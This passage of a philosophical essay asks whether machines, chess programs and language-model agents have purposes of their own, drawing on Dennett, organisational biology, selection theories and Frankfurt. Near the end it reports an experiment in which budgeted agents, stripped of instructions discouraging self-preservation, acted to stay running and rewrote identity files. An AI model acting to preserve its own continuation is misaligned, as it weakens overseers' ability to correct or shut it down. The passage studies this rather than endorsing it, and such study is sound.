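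Taylor considered it an empirical question whether behaviour follows teleological laws. A system can appear to obey such a law while more basic laws of the ordinary type explain why it does. For example, a homing torpedo turns left, roughly speaking, whenever a left turn is required to hit the ship. But its wiring explains this, and the "law" would stop holding if someone swapped two wires.

So Taylor's reply can't show that the torpedo, or any other machine whose circuits we understand, has a purpose. It would give people a kind of purpose that machines lack, but only if brain research failed to find a mechanical explanation of human behavior like the one engineers already have for torpedoes. Neuroscientists have generally kept looking for ordinary causes, and it is hard to point to a result that forced them to adopt a teleological law.

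In a later essay, *How is mechanism conceivable?*, Taylor asked whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be a mechanist one. He thought common sense had solid arguments on both sides. If it doesn't have to be, neuroscience might explain everything we do and still need purposive concepts of its own. This is possible, but a defence of human ends on this basis depends on a guess about what such a science would look like.

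Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, don't think a defender of purpose has to make that bet. For the sake of argument, they accept determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix what happens next. They distinguish it from *reductionism*, the idea that particle physics can in principle explain everything in, say, economics. Their example is a helium balloon drifting around a room. Physical laws determine every collision of every atom, yet the atoms can be anywhere inside the balloon, and the balloon's movement determines where they are on average. If someone asks why the helium is now near the window, the balloon's drift seems a perfectly good answer, even though each atom has a complete history of collisions.

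### Two levels of explanation

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed a similar combination for psychology, a *non-reductive* mechanism, in *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972). She accepted that purposive behaviour depends entirely on bodily mechanisms, so she did not dispute premise 1. But she denied that this dependence makes purposive explanations superfluous or translatable into mechanical ones.

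Boden used computer programs to show how this could work. Suppose a programmer explains that a machine is comparing its present position with a stored description of the position it is trying to reach. Electrical events carry out the comparison, but the programmer has grouped them by what they represent, and a list of voltages contains no such grouping. The same is true of the man on the ladder. His hat may have blown into the next garden an hour ago, but the hat as he thinks of it still explains his climb, and a description of the physical objects on the roof would leave that out. Boden's approach therefore also deals with goal-objects that don't exist, which were a serious problem for the 1943 definition.

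Some philosophers of biology instead divide explanations by the question they answer. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs report Denis Walsh's view that mechanistic explanations answer "how" questions, teleological explanations answer "why" questions, and each can be complete without the other. They also report a comparison with viscosity, which physicists define using concepts at its own scale, such as density, without specifying the molecules of a particular liquid. Physicists count viscosity as real because they need it to predict and explain how fluids behave.

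Kim would probably object that "why did he climb?" can itself be a request for a cause, and that two answers to that request compete, whatever we call them. This seems right. The comparison with viscosity is more persuasive than the distinction between questions, because it doesn't require the two explanations to be independent. Honey's viscosity depends on its molecules but still explains why honey pours slowly.

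### A chess program, predicted twice

A computer is playing White, with its king on g1 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8, shut in behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on b2. It is White's turn. What will the computer play?

A physicist could predict that a chess computer will play rook to e8 by starting from the voltage on every transistor and following billions of switching events. A chess player who knows only that the program tries to win can predict the same move in a few seconds, because it is checkmate. Daniel Dennett used the chess computer to introduce three ways of predicting a system. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up. In the *design stance*, we rely on how its designers meant it to work, for example by reading the program. In the *intentional stance*, we ask what a rational agent would do if it had the beliefs and goals that the system ought to have.

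The two predictions agree here, but they come apart when something changes.

| Change | Prediction from the circuits | Prediction from the aim of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Same program on a new type of chip | Has to start again from the new circuits | Rook to e8, as before |
| A different program, also built to win | Has to start again | Rook to e8, as before |
| Slower chip, same time limit, a much harder position | Gives the exact move, and shows that the search stopped early | A strong move, which may be wrong |
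| Program altered so that it tries to lose | Some other move | Wrong until the observer revises the aim |

The chess player's description leaves out how long the machine will take, whether it will overheat, and which of two equally good moves it will play. The physicist predicts all of this correctly. But a physicist with complete descriptions of both chips would have two long calculations that happen to end in the same move. Neither would explain why the machines play the same move, or why a third machine with a different design would probably play it too.

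If only the chip changes, a sceptic can explain the agreement by the shared program, without mentioning winning. That explanation fails if the program changes too, since one program might search through millions of positions while another relies mainly on a trained network. Their common feature is that both select moves that lead to a win.

This defence is weaker for a thermostat. A control-theoretic description applies whether the sensor is a metal strip or a chip, so it covers the same range of devices as the statement that the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees. The end is still reinterpretable, but it can still be real, because the thermostat's goal may consist of the reference value. In that case, the two descriptions refer to one cause, which is the first of the relations between causes that Kim allowed.

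### Real patterns

Dennett's opponents complained that the intentional stance makes goals a matter of convenience. They argued that the chess player needs to talk about winning because she can't follow billions of transistors, and that a being with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to. Dennett answered in his 1981 essay "True Believers" by imagining Martians who can predict every physical event. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they could still miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

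Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a more exact criterion. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Dennett illustrates this with six arrays of dots, made from the same row of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise. For most of them, "bars, with these exceptions" is much shorter than a full list of dots. In the noisiest array, there are so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the full list, so the pattern no longer exists.

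In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule, which determines everything that happens. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be in 400 steps without calculating any cell, as long as nothing gets in its way. Dennett adds that such patterns could in principle form a computer that plays chess. An observer could still predict every cell from the rule, but could also predict the computer's moves from its aim of winning.

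On this view, premise 2 is false because a complete low-level explanation can leave out a pattern that another explanation captures. The pattern is real, so the end is more than a manner of speaking. But Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same noisy behaviour and both predict it well. Showing that some pattern exists is not enough to settle which goal a system has, or to measure how much a goal helps to predict the system's behaviour.

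### Changing the goal and changing the details

Compression alone may not satisfy someone who wants to know what caused the rook to move. According to *interventionism*, an account of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, X is a cause of Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. Let A be the program's aim, H the physical details of the machine and M the move in the position above.

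- Keep A at "win" and vary H over many working machines: M remains rook to e8.
- Change A from "win" to "lose", altering as little else as possible: M changes.

In a simple program, the second intervention might only reverse the sign of the score the program gives to positions. So the aim affects the move, while most of the physical details do not. Animals provide similar cases. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* repeats Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that if you flood a maze after a rat has learned where the food is, the rat will swim to the food. It makes quite different muscle movements but arrives at the same place. Moving the food and letting the rat learn its new position would change the destination.

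A sceptic may object that nobody can change a program's aim without changing something physical. Reversing the sign of the score means changing the state of some memory cell, so the sceptic will say that the memory cell causes the change in behaviour. The sceptic may add that to show the aim itself matters, we would have to change it while holding every physical detail fixed, which is impossible.

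This demand seems too strong. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas while holding the motion of every molecule fixed, but heating a gas still makes it expand. The memory cell matters only because of its role in choosing moves, and on a different machine another cell, or thousands of weights in a network, might play the same role. I think this is the best reply to premise 2, because it explains how an end can make a difference to behaviour without being an extra force alongside the mechanism. The reply works only if some definite change counts as changing the aim. Such a change is easy to specify for a program with a scoring rule, but for the maze network, finding one takes research.

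### What a language model wants

Interpretationists apply this way of thinking to all minds. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Dennett and Donald Davidson the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave, in speech and otherwise, in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. In "What Does ChatGPT Want?", Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman extend this view to language models under the name *objective interpretationism*. Goldstein explains in a comment on the pauldfr Substack that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the best account of its behaviour includes them. He compares them to tectonic plates, which are real exactly when the best account of the geological evidence includes them. Nobody thinks tectonic plates are merely "as if" objects, and he sees no reason to treat a language model's desires differently.

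*AI Wellbeing* describes a language agent in a simulated town. Researchers gave the agent an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It then held many conversations during its day, and the party gradually took shape. The sceptic's argument looks powerful because every word the agent produced follows from its model's weights, its input and a rule for selecting words. These would in principle account for each conversation, but without the goal, little unifies the conversations or explains why they led to a party.

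Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, similarly defend attributing attitudes to language models on the grounds that it lets us predict them more efficiently, including what they would have done in other circumstances. Interpretationism, as they describe it, requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour but not a particular internal state for each attitude. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* adds that thinking of a model as graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone write a useful prompt.

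It is less clear who has the desires. The same model may produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a rude pirate in another. Goldstein thinks each conversation is roughly its own agent, so it is a mistake to look for a single set of desires belonging to the model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to a conversation and its memory, but he calls it a quasi-agent with *quasi-desires*. He defines quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires as interpretationists define beliefs and desires, and leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, seeming to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

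Congdon also objects that the standard is too easy to meet, because ELIZA would have quasi-desires too. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes the same objection to interpretationism in general, that it ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems.

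An interpretationist can address the case of ELIZA by asking which theory of its behaviour is best. If ELIZA wanted to help the user, we would expect it to ask about her mother when she mentions her mother, and to suggest a doctor when she reports chest pains. It does ask about her mother, but it is more likely to respond to the chest pains by asking how long she has had them. ELIZA's short list of rules correctly predicts both responses, so the best theory doesn't need to include a desire to help. No equally short list is available for a modern language model.

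Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good evidence that language models represent the world, but regard the evidence on whether they have desires as less decisive. They consider the challenge that shallow shortcuts could fully explain what the models do. This challenge is stronger than the sceptic's original one. An explanation by weights and an explanation by desire can both be right about the same behaviour, but explanations by shortcut and by desire predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If the party-planning agent only continues conversations the way stories about parties usually go, it may keep inviting guests after learning that the café has burned down, whereas an agent that wanted the party would look for another room.

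Role play raises a further difficulty. Suppose a user asks a model to be a pirate who wants gold, and for an hour it says what such a pirate would say. The best theory of its behaviour during that hour might include a desire for gold. But an actor playing a pirate could say the same things, and we don't think the actor wants gold, because we know he would drop the role if the theatre caught fire. A model will usually drop the role as soon as the user asks it to, which suggests that its more stable desire, if it has one, is to do what the user asks. Interpretationists can agree if they count what the agent would do as well as what it did, but their theory then depends on behaviour that may never have been observed.

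Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, an interpreter who starts from what the model "said" wrongly assumes that its words have literal meaning. The objection has less force for an agent that acts through tools. When an agent deletes duplicate entries from a customer list, the list changes whether or not the agent's words mean anything, and an interpreter could start from that change.

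### A real end and its owner

If Dennett or the interventionists are right, the chess program was going to play rook to e8 rather than any other move because it selects moves that win, and this would be true even if nobody described it that way. Its aim would then not depend on an observer's description, as an autonomous end must not.

But the aim may still depend on what an outside party wants. A programmer wanted a machine that wins at chess, wrote the scoring rule accordingly, and could change the rule to make the machine play to lose. The party planner's goal likewise came from a sentence that its designers wrote, no matter how much of its behavior that sentence explains. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge digs a trench there because of the order, but the order still came from his commander. Someone who wants to show that a machine's end is its own therefore has to find something about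 the machine or its history that would make it so.

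## Where an end of one's own could come from

A system's own ends might come from its needs. Jonas thought that a torpedo has no end of its own because nothing that happens matters to it, whereas an animal that finds no food will die. Ends might also come from the process that shaped the system, since training could give a network ends much as natural selection gave hearts a purpose. Or perhaps an end becomes one's own when one examines it and keeps it, as the farmer's daughter would if she thought hard about leaving and decided to stay.

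### Parts that produce one another

Attempts to find purpose in how living things maintain themselves usually start from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which contrasts organisms with watches. Every part of a watch is there for the sake of the whole, because a watchmaker planned the whole and made the parts to fit it. But the cogs don't make one another, and the watch can't replace a broken one.

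Kant thought that the parts of a living thing depend on the whole and also produce one another. A tree's leaves grow from its branches, and the branches would die without the leaves. The tree also makes itself grow, using what it takes in, and it produces other trees. Kant called such a thing a *natural purpose*.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains that the parts of an organism seem to follow an idea of the whole, yet no maker has that idea and the laws of motion don't supply one. Kant therefore treated purpose as a guide for research and didn't conclude that trees really have purposes. Biologists have to study organisms as if somebody had designed them, without asserting that anybody did.

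The laws of physics account equally well for a healthy chick and for one too malformed to live. Those laws contain no standard by which the malformed chick is a failure, so a biologist who calls it one is relying on an idea of what a chick should be like. Later writers wanted to show that things can go wrong for the chick itself, even if no biologist has such an idea.

### Jonas on need

Jonas looked for the source of an organism's own ends in metabolism. A stone stays a stone if nothing happens to it, but an animal must keep replacing the matter in its body or die. He called this "needful freedom". The animal is free because it keeps its form while matter passes through it, and needful because it depends on its surroundings for more matter. Since it needs food, finding food matters to it. Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, takes this to be the core of Jonas's objection to cybernetics, which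 described how systems steer but had no concept of need.

Jonas also thought that we recognise living things, and know that there are needs, because we are alive and experience need ourselves. He imagined an observer who knew physics perfectly and nothing else. This observer could account for every particle in an animal, but would see only a temporary collection of particles, not an individual with something at stake.

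This claim is harder to accept than the one about metabolism. Knowing what hunger is like doesn't tell us whether a bacterium short of sugar has any similar experience. The claim still influenced Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, whose "Life after Kant" (2002) combined Jonas's ideas with the theory of *autopoiesis*, on which a living system continually produces its own components. They argued that by producing itself, a cell has a perspective from which some things are good and others bad, so Kant's natural purposes are real. This became an important idea in *enactivism*, an approach that explains the mind by the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that it projects human experience onto all of life. Sachs thinks that a scientific theory can avoid this problem by describing need without appealing to experience.

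### The organisational account

The theory that Sachs has in mind is the *organisational account*, which Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich, Alvaro Moreno and Maël Montévil developed. Its basic notion is a *constraint*, which is something that channels a process and stays the same for as long as the process takes. A blood vessel directs the flow of blood and is much the same after each heartbeat, though over a longer period the body has to maintain it. Nahas reports the definition of *closure* for a set of constraints. The set is closed if every constraint C in it meets two conditions:

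1. C depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on C.

In a cell, enzymes help to make the fats in the membrane. The membrane keeps conditions inside the cell stable enough for newly made enzymes to fold into their working shapes. Closure doesn't mean isolation, since the cell must keep taking in food and getting rid of heat and waste. The argument from closure to purpose goes roughly like this:

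1. An organism lasts only as long as something keeps supplying it with energy and rebuilding its parts.
2. The organism's own activity does much of this, so what it does is part of the reason it still exists.
3. Some outcomes of its activity therefore help it to go on existing, and others threaten to end it.
4. Outcomes that help it to go on existing are good for it, and outcomes that threaten to end it are bad for it.
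5. So its activity has an end, its own continued existence, which doesn't depend on what anyone else wants or how anyone describes it.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary biology. Most of the philosophical argument is in step 4, which introduces value. If that step is right, it also provides a possible source for the interests that Bedau thought a goal must serve.

### A flame, a salmon and a robot

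A candle flame seems to fit the first three steps too. Its heat melts the wax, the wax rises up the wick, and the burning wax produces more heat. But hardly anyone thinks a draught is literally bad for the flame.

Defenders of the organisational account reply that a flame doesn't make its own wick or find another candle. Sachs distinguishes a *self-organising* system, which keeps a pattern going under conditions it doesn't affect, from a *self-determining* system, which takes over some of those conditions. A cell is self-determining in this sense because it maintains its own membrane and absorbs its own fuel.

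This may not be enough, though. A large forest fire also affects some of the conditions that keep it going, since it dries out the trees in front of it and can create winds that feed it. One could answer that a fire has no lasting structures that keep one another in repair. That seems true, but it doesn't yet explain why having such structures would turn a mere effect into something good for the system. Sachs concedes in a note that it isn't entirely clear how adding constraints explains the difference.

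Self-sacrifice poses the opposite problem, because its apparent ends don't help the individual survive. Nahas gives the example of salmon, which die after swimming upriver to spawn. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends the view that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring or other relatives. This explains how such behaviour could evolve, but the benefit goes to a lineage, whereas on the organisational account, ends were supposed to belong to the individual organism.

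Its defenders could extend the organisation across generations, so that spawning helps to maintain something that includes the young salmon. This seems reasonable for salmon, but it doesn't help with a soldier who dies holding a bridge so that strangers can escape, even though he may have made that end his own as fully as anyone can.

A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when its battery is low, which keeps it running, much as searching for food keeps an animal alive. But if the battery goes flat, the robot only stops. Its owner can charge it a month later and it will work as before, whereas nobody can restart a mouse that has starved. Recharging also doesn't repair the robot's motor or make it a new wheel, so its parts have nothing like closure.

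Suppose the robot works in Antarctica, makes and fits its own spare parts, and uses its battery to power a heater that keeps its circuits from cracking. A flat battery would now destroy it, and at some point the organisational account would have to allow that the robot has an end of its own. But that end would be to go on existing. Cleaning the floor would still be the owner's end unless it helped the robot survive. Similarly, on this account, neither the cheese nor the corner can be the maze network's own end, however persistently it goes there, because neither helps to keep the network in existence.

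### What Sachs thinks cybernetics missed

Sachs agrees with Jonas that a homing torpedo has no purpose of its own, but disagrees that this rules out a scientific explanation of purpose. Sachs thinks the cyberneticians were right to try to explain purpose by circular causation but chose the wrong kind.

In a torpedo, a signal circulates through a fixed structure, and the steering doesn't produce the microphone or the rudder. An organism's activity, by contrast, rebuilds the parts that carry it out. Sachs calls the organism's circle constitutional and the torpedo's informational. He thinks the constitutional circle also explains Jonas's needful freedom. Closure protects the organism from many changes in its surroundings, which makes it relatively free, but maintaining closure takes energy and materials from outside, which makes it needful.

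This is a real difference between a torpedo and a cat, and the 1943 definition left it out. A torpedo that reaches its goal blows itself up, so it would be strange to explain its steering by its own continued existence. The feedback and organisational accounts are compatible. An animal that keeps its temperature steady does so by feedback, and the organisational account adds that a steady temperature helps to maintain the animal that produces it. Feedback would then explain how the animal pursues an end, and closure would explain why that end is the animal's own.

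But Sachs's argument works only if closure gives a system a purpose. Following Mossio and Bich, he says that a self-determining system is its own final cause, that is, it exists for its own sake. Someone who doubts step 4 can accept everything he says about the structure of organisms and still ask why their survival is an end rather than just an effect.

### Nahas's objections

Nahas puts this doubt in terms of norms, using an argument by the philosopher Luca Corti. According to the organisational account, a heart ought to pump because the organism, and therefore the heart, would otherwise cease to exist. Corti objects that we can't infer what ought to happen from what something needs in order to exist. A soap bubble will burst if its film gets too thin, but it doesn't follow that the film ought to stay thick. An organism maintains itself in a much more elaborate way, but we would still need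 a reason to think that its existence has value. Corti thinks defenders of the organisational account could add the claim that it does, but would have to argue for it separately.

Nahas also objects that the account takes the dependence of a system's existence on its activity to show both that the system has an end and what that end is. This makes continued existence the only possible end. Yet people whistle, which makes no difference to their chances of survival, and smoke, which lowers them. Play may help an animal survive in the long run, and perhaps whistling does too, but this can't be how we know what a whistling person is trying to do.

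Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran tried to solve this by treating habits as self-maintaining in their own right. Acting on a habit makes it easier to act on it again, so habits can have norms that go beyond biological survival. Nahas replies that someone who waves to a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not to be able to wave again. On their proposal, the end also seems to belong to the habit instead of the person. Nahas compares this to alien hand syndrome, in which someone's hand acts against their will.

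Nahas doesn't regard these objections as decisive. He prefers a theory on which agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, and we can observe them doing so. This makes it easier to say what the salmon and the whistler are doing. But it assumes that there are goals, whereas the organisational account at least tries to explain them.

### Training as selection

The salmon is much less of a problem if ends come from natural selection. Larry Wright argued in the 1970s that stating a thing's function means explaining why it is there by citing something it does. *Selected-effects* theories apply this to organisms. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by doing so. Similarly, the function of the salmon's journey is reproduction, even though the salmon dies.

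Training might do the same for a neural network. A policy learned through reinforcement learning exists because it led to reward in training, much as a heart exists because of what earlier hearts did.

One could object that natural selection requires a population that reproduces, whereas training repeatedly alters a single set of weights. But some versions of the theory, such as Justin Garson's, also count processes within one lifetime in which a brain keeps some connections and loses others. Reinforcement learning is fairly similar, because the network tries rival moves. The first stage of training a language model is less similar, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the model's prediction closer to the next word of a real text, rather than selecting among alternatives the model has tried. A language-model agent has usually had both kinds of training.

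If training does count as selection, then Langosco and colleagues' training selected for reaching the cheese, even though every route to the cheese was also a route to the corner. The reward program checked for cheese, not for the corner. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference between selecting something and selecting *for* it with a toy that contains balls of several sizes, only the smallest of which can fall through its holes. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects *for* smallness, even though every ball it selects is green. On this assumption about training, a network that heads for an empty corner is malfunctioning.

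That accurately describes what the designers wanted, but it's a poor predictor of what the network will do. If we think the network's goal is the cheese, we'll keep wrongly predicting that it will turn round. A selected-effects theorist could reply that reaching the cheese is the policy's function and leave open what its goal is. This seems sensible, but then we haven't learned the network's end from what it was selected for.

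Gambarotto (2023), in *Teleology and mechanism*, argues that selected-effects theories make functions objective but still attribute them to an organism from outside, because the functions come from a process that extends beyond the organism. Breeders selected sheepdogs to herd sheep for shepherds. A sheepdog in a city park may try to herd the ducks, and it seems natural to say that the dog itself wants to. If so, something about the dog now must make that want its own, because its breeding was for the benefit of shepherds.

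Sachs objects more generally that selection presupposes organisms that already keep themselves alive, so it can't explain why there are purposes in the first place. If he is right, training can't be the original source of a network's ends, because a network with random weights doesn't keep itself going.

Two philosophers have drawn more favourable conclusions about trained systems without relying on life. Patrick Butlin argues in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" that artificial systems that use reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks those that search ahead using a model of their environment can also act for reasons. Leonard Dung proposes in "Understanding Artificial Agency" that agency varies along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning, so a system could plan well but have little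 autonomy. These views make it easier to accept that a trained network is some kind of agent, but a network can be an agent in this sense even if its developers chose its goal.

### Examining an end

The remaining idea is that an end is one's own if one can examine it and then keep or drop it. Its best-known source is Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt describes two people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to be free of that desire, and feels helpless when he acts on it. The willing addict is glad to have the desire and would try to get it back if it faded. Both take the drug, but the desire is more fully the willing addict's own because he wants it to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on a *wanton*.

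A familiar objection is that the higher desire might not be one's own either. A cult could make a recruit want to obey its leader and also make her glad that she wants to. We could ask whether she endorses being glad, but the cult might have caused that too. It seems more useful to ask what would change her mind. If she would leave on learning that the leader had invented his miracles, her end depends partly on reasons she can assess. If nothing could change her mind, her approval is weak evidence that the end is her own.

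This matters for language models because it is very easy to get one to endorse its goals in words. Training may have produced that response, and a different prompt might produce the opposite one. A link between the model's assessments and its actions would be better evidence. Suppose an agent is deleting duplicate entries from a customer list and notices that some of the "duplicates" are twins who live at the same address. If it stops deleting them, it has changed its plan for a reason. But it has probably dropped one end only to serve another that the user gave it, an accurate list.

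To endorse an end in Frankfurt's sense, the agent would also have to be able to assess the ends behind its plans. We would want its assessment to depend on how good the reasons it hears are, not on how skillfully or confidently someone states them. If it gave up an end, we would expect it to stop pursuing that end in later tasks without a reminder. It would also need to be able to keep an end when a user pressed for a change. A program that drops any goal after three failures wouldn't qualify, because it never assesses whether the goal is worth having.

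Nobody chooses all of their own standards, because people's assessments have to start somewhere, often with what their parents taught them. It would therefore be unfair to require this of a machine, even if every assessment it makes traces back to a standard its developers put there.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) proposes a related condition for moral responsibility: an agent must have reasons, commitments and the capacity to attribute actions to itself. It distinguishes this from a thin kind of normativity that applies wherever an output can be correct or incorrect, as with a weather forecast. But responsibility requires more than having an end. A cat hunting a mouse has presumably never examined its interest in mice, and we don't hold it responsible, but the interest still seems to be its own. Endorsement may therefore be only one way of having an end of one's own.

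### The case that present systems have no ends of their own

Jaeger argues that artificial "agents" aren't agents, because an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. People supply its instructions, data and target. Machine learning can hide this by making the instructions very indirect, but he thinks even the most capable language model is carrying out a task that people gave it.

This is harder to maintain for the maze network, since nobody intended it to go to the corner. Its designers caused it to do so through the reward and mazes they chose, but in that sense parents and natural selection also impose goals on people. Jaeger could say that going to the corner is an accident of training rather than a goal. That may be right, but his argument about outside instructions doesn't establish it.

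Jaeger has a stronger argument from the way organisms work. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, the genes help produce the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate this self-production to some extent, but he argues that the simulation would be incomplete and wouldn't be alive. He thinks artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. One can doubt this prediction and still accept his point about ends, since a machine could be extremely capable without having any needs.

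The separation of software from hardware seems relevant to need. If a computer burns, its owner can run the same program on another, so the program has less at stake in what happens to any particular machine. It's less clear that separation rules out reasons and commitments. If someone could copy the farmer's daughter into a new body, it would be odd to say she had never really wanted the farm.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give a more detailed test. They say that an agent must satisfy three conditions:

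- *Individuality:* it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity:* its own organisation determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* it is the source of its actions and regulates its relations with its surroundings.

A bacterium satisfies all three conditions when it swims towards sugar. It makes its own components, sugar is good for it because of how it maintains itself, and it changes its own movement to get more. The last condition isn't redundant, because a hospital patient may benefit from what a nurse does to him even though the action is the nurse's.

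Barandiaran and Almendros, who describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the last. People maintain it, and it is unclear whether the model is the text going through the network, the network's operations or the hardware. Its training goal came from outside. It does nothing until prompted, although they accept that memory, planning and tools can make it more like the source of its actions.

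Some of their evidence is weaker for an agent with a harness than for a simple chatbot. They say a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it. But when an agent's command fails, the harness can pass the error message back to it, and the agent may fix the command without a person's help. An enactivist would reply that the error counts as an error only because somebody set the task. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that artificial systems have no standards of success of their own because people specify their goals in advance.

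The deeper disagreement is about whether agency requires self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models can easily count as agents. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes three positions on autonomy. The strictest enactivists require a metabolism, so on their view present machines can't be autonomous. Others accept artificial forms of self-maintenance that don't copy biology. Functionalists think the right kind of prediction, control and self-regulation is enough, so for them ChatGPT's lack of a metabolism doesn't show that it lacks agency.

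But functionalists still have to explain what makes an end a system's own. A system can predict, plan and regulate itself entirely in the service of someone else's project, as Jonas's pilot does when he follows orders. The pilot has other ends that could lead him to refuse. A functionalist who thinks that a machine has ends of its own should be able to point to something in the machine that could lead it to refuse too.

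### Agents that can run out of money

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build language-model agents that have something at stake. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with a fixed monthly budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would count as dead. The agents had no assigned task, but they could send messages, use online services and try to earn an income. The group reports that the agents earned some money from outside.

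In one episode, an agent was waking up every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget overnight on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers made the interval longer, the agent named itself Sami and rewrote the file that describes who it is, beginning with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The file matters because the underlying model keeps no memory between sessions, so each session starts by reading files that earlier sessions wrote. The agents also have a file of policies on how to act. A background process suggests changes to it based on experience, and the agent can follow or ignore them.

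These agents are closer to the Antarctic robot than to the vacuum cleaner, because their actions affect whether they keep running. But running out of money doesn't damage a model's weights or erase its files, and the researchers could presumably restart a "dead" agent by adding to its budget. The researchers also created accounts for the agents and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life or full autonomy.

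Rewriting an identity file looks a little like endorsement, because the agent changes something that will guide its later behaviour. To know whether it is, we would have to find out whether the agent rewrites the file because it has assessed its ends or because such a character would write that sort of file. The researchers had removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation and that told the agent to see itself as an assistant. They didn't put their account of the experiment in the agents' prompts, but they didn't hide it either, and several agents discussed the research.

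When an agent's survival depends on its budget, it might save money because it wants to go on existing. It might also save money because it is carrying out a task its designers set by giving it the budget, or continuing a story about an AI that is short of cash. A useful follow-up would guarantee similar agents' survival and give them a budget that keeps something else running, such as a stranger's newsletter. If they were just as careful with the money, their thrift in the original experiment would be poor evidence that they were trying to survive.

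## When a goal is more than one description among many

Any behaviour fits an unlimited number of goals. An agent's thrift, for example, may fit the goal of surviving or of carrying out a task. For whatever a system does, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else, which makes the system a perfect maximiser of that function. This works even for a stone, whether it lies still or rolls. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

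These attributions are useless because nobody can write the function until the behaviour is over. The goal "win at chess" is different because a spectator can write it down before the game and use it to predict the moves. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn this difference into a definition.

### One policy, many rewards

The problem has a mathematical form in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer the reward function behind a policy, for example so that a robot can learn a task by watching an expert. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They noted that many of these functions are degenerate, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019). The simplest example gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

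Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the expert's policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. But if rewards can depend on actions, a reward for doing exactly what the expert did easily meets this criterion.

Other alternatives look more sensible and are therefore more misleading. Suppose a reward function gives a mouse ten points for reaching the cheese. Suppose we then add a rule that gives it one point whenever it enters the left half of the maze, and takes the point back when it leaves or when the run ends. If the mouse starts on the right, and points count the same whenever they are earned, every route earns the same total as before. The same routes are still best, but someone reading the new function might think the mouse likes the left half.

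*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result that covers all such cases for one type of agent, which chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. For a policy π, the reward for taking action a in state s at step t has to be

r(s, a, t) = log π(a | s, t) + ν(s, t) − γE[ν(s′, t+1)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The function ν can assign any number to each state, provided it assigns zero to the states where a run ends. Every choice of ν gives a reward function that produces the same policy. With no discount, the ν terms cancel over a whole run, except the one for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The ν terms work like the point for the left half of the maze.

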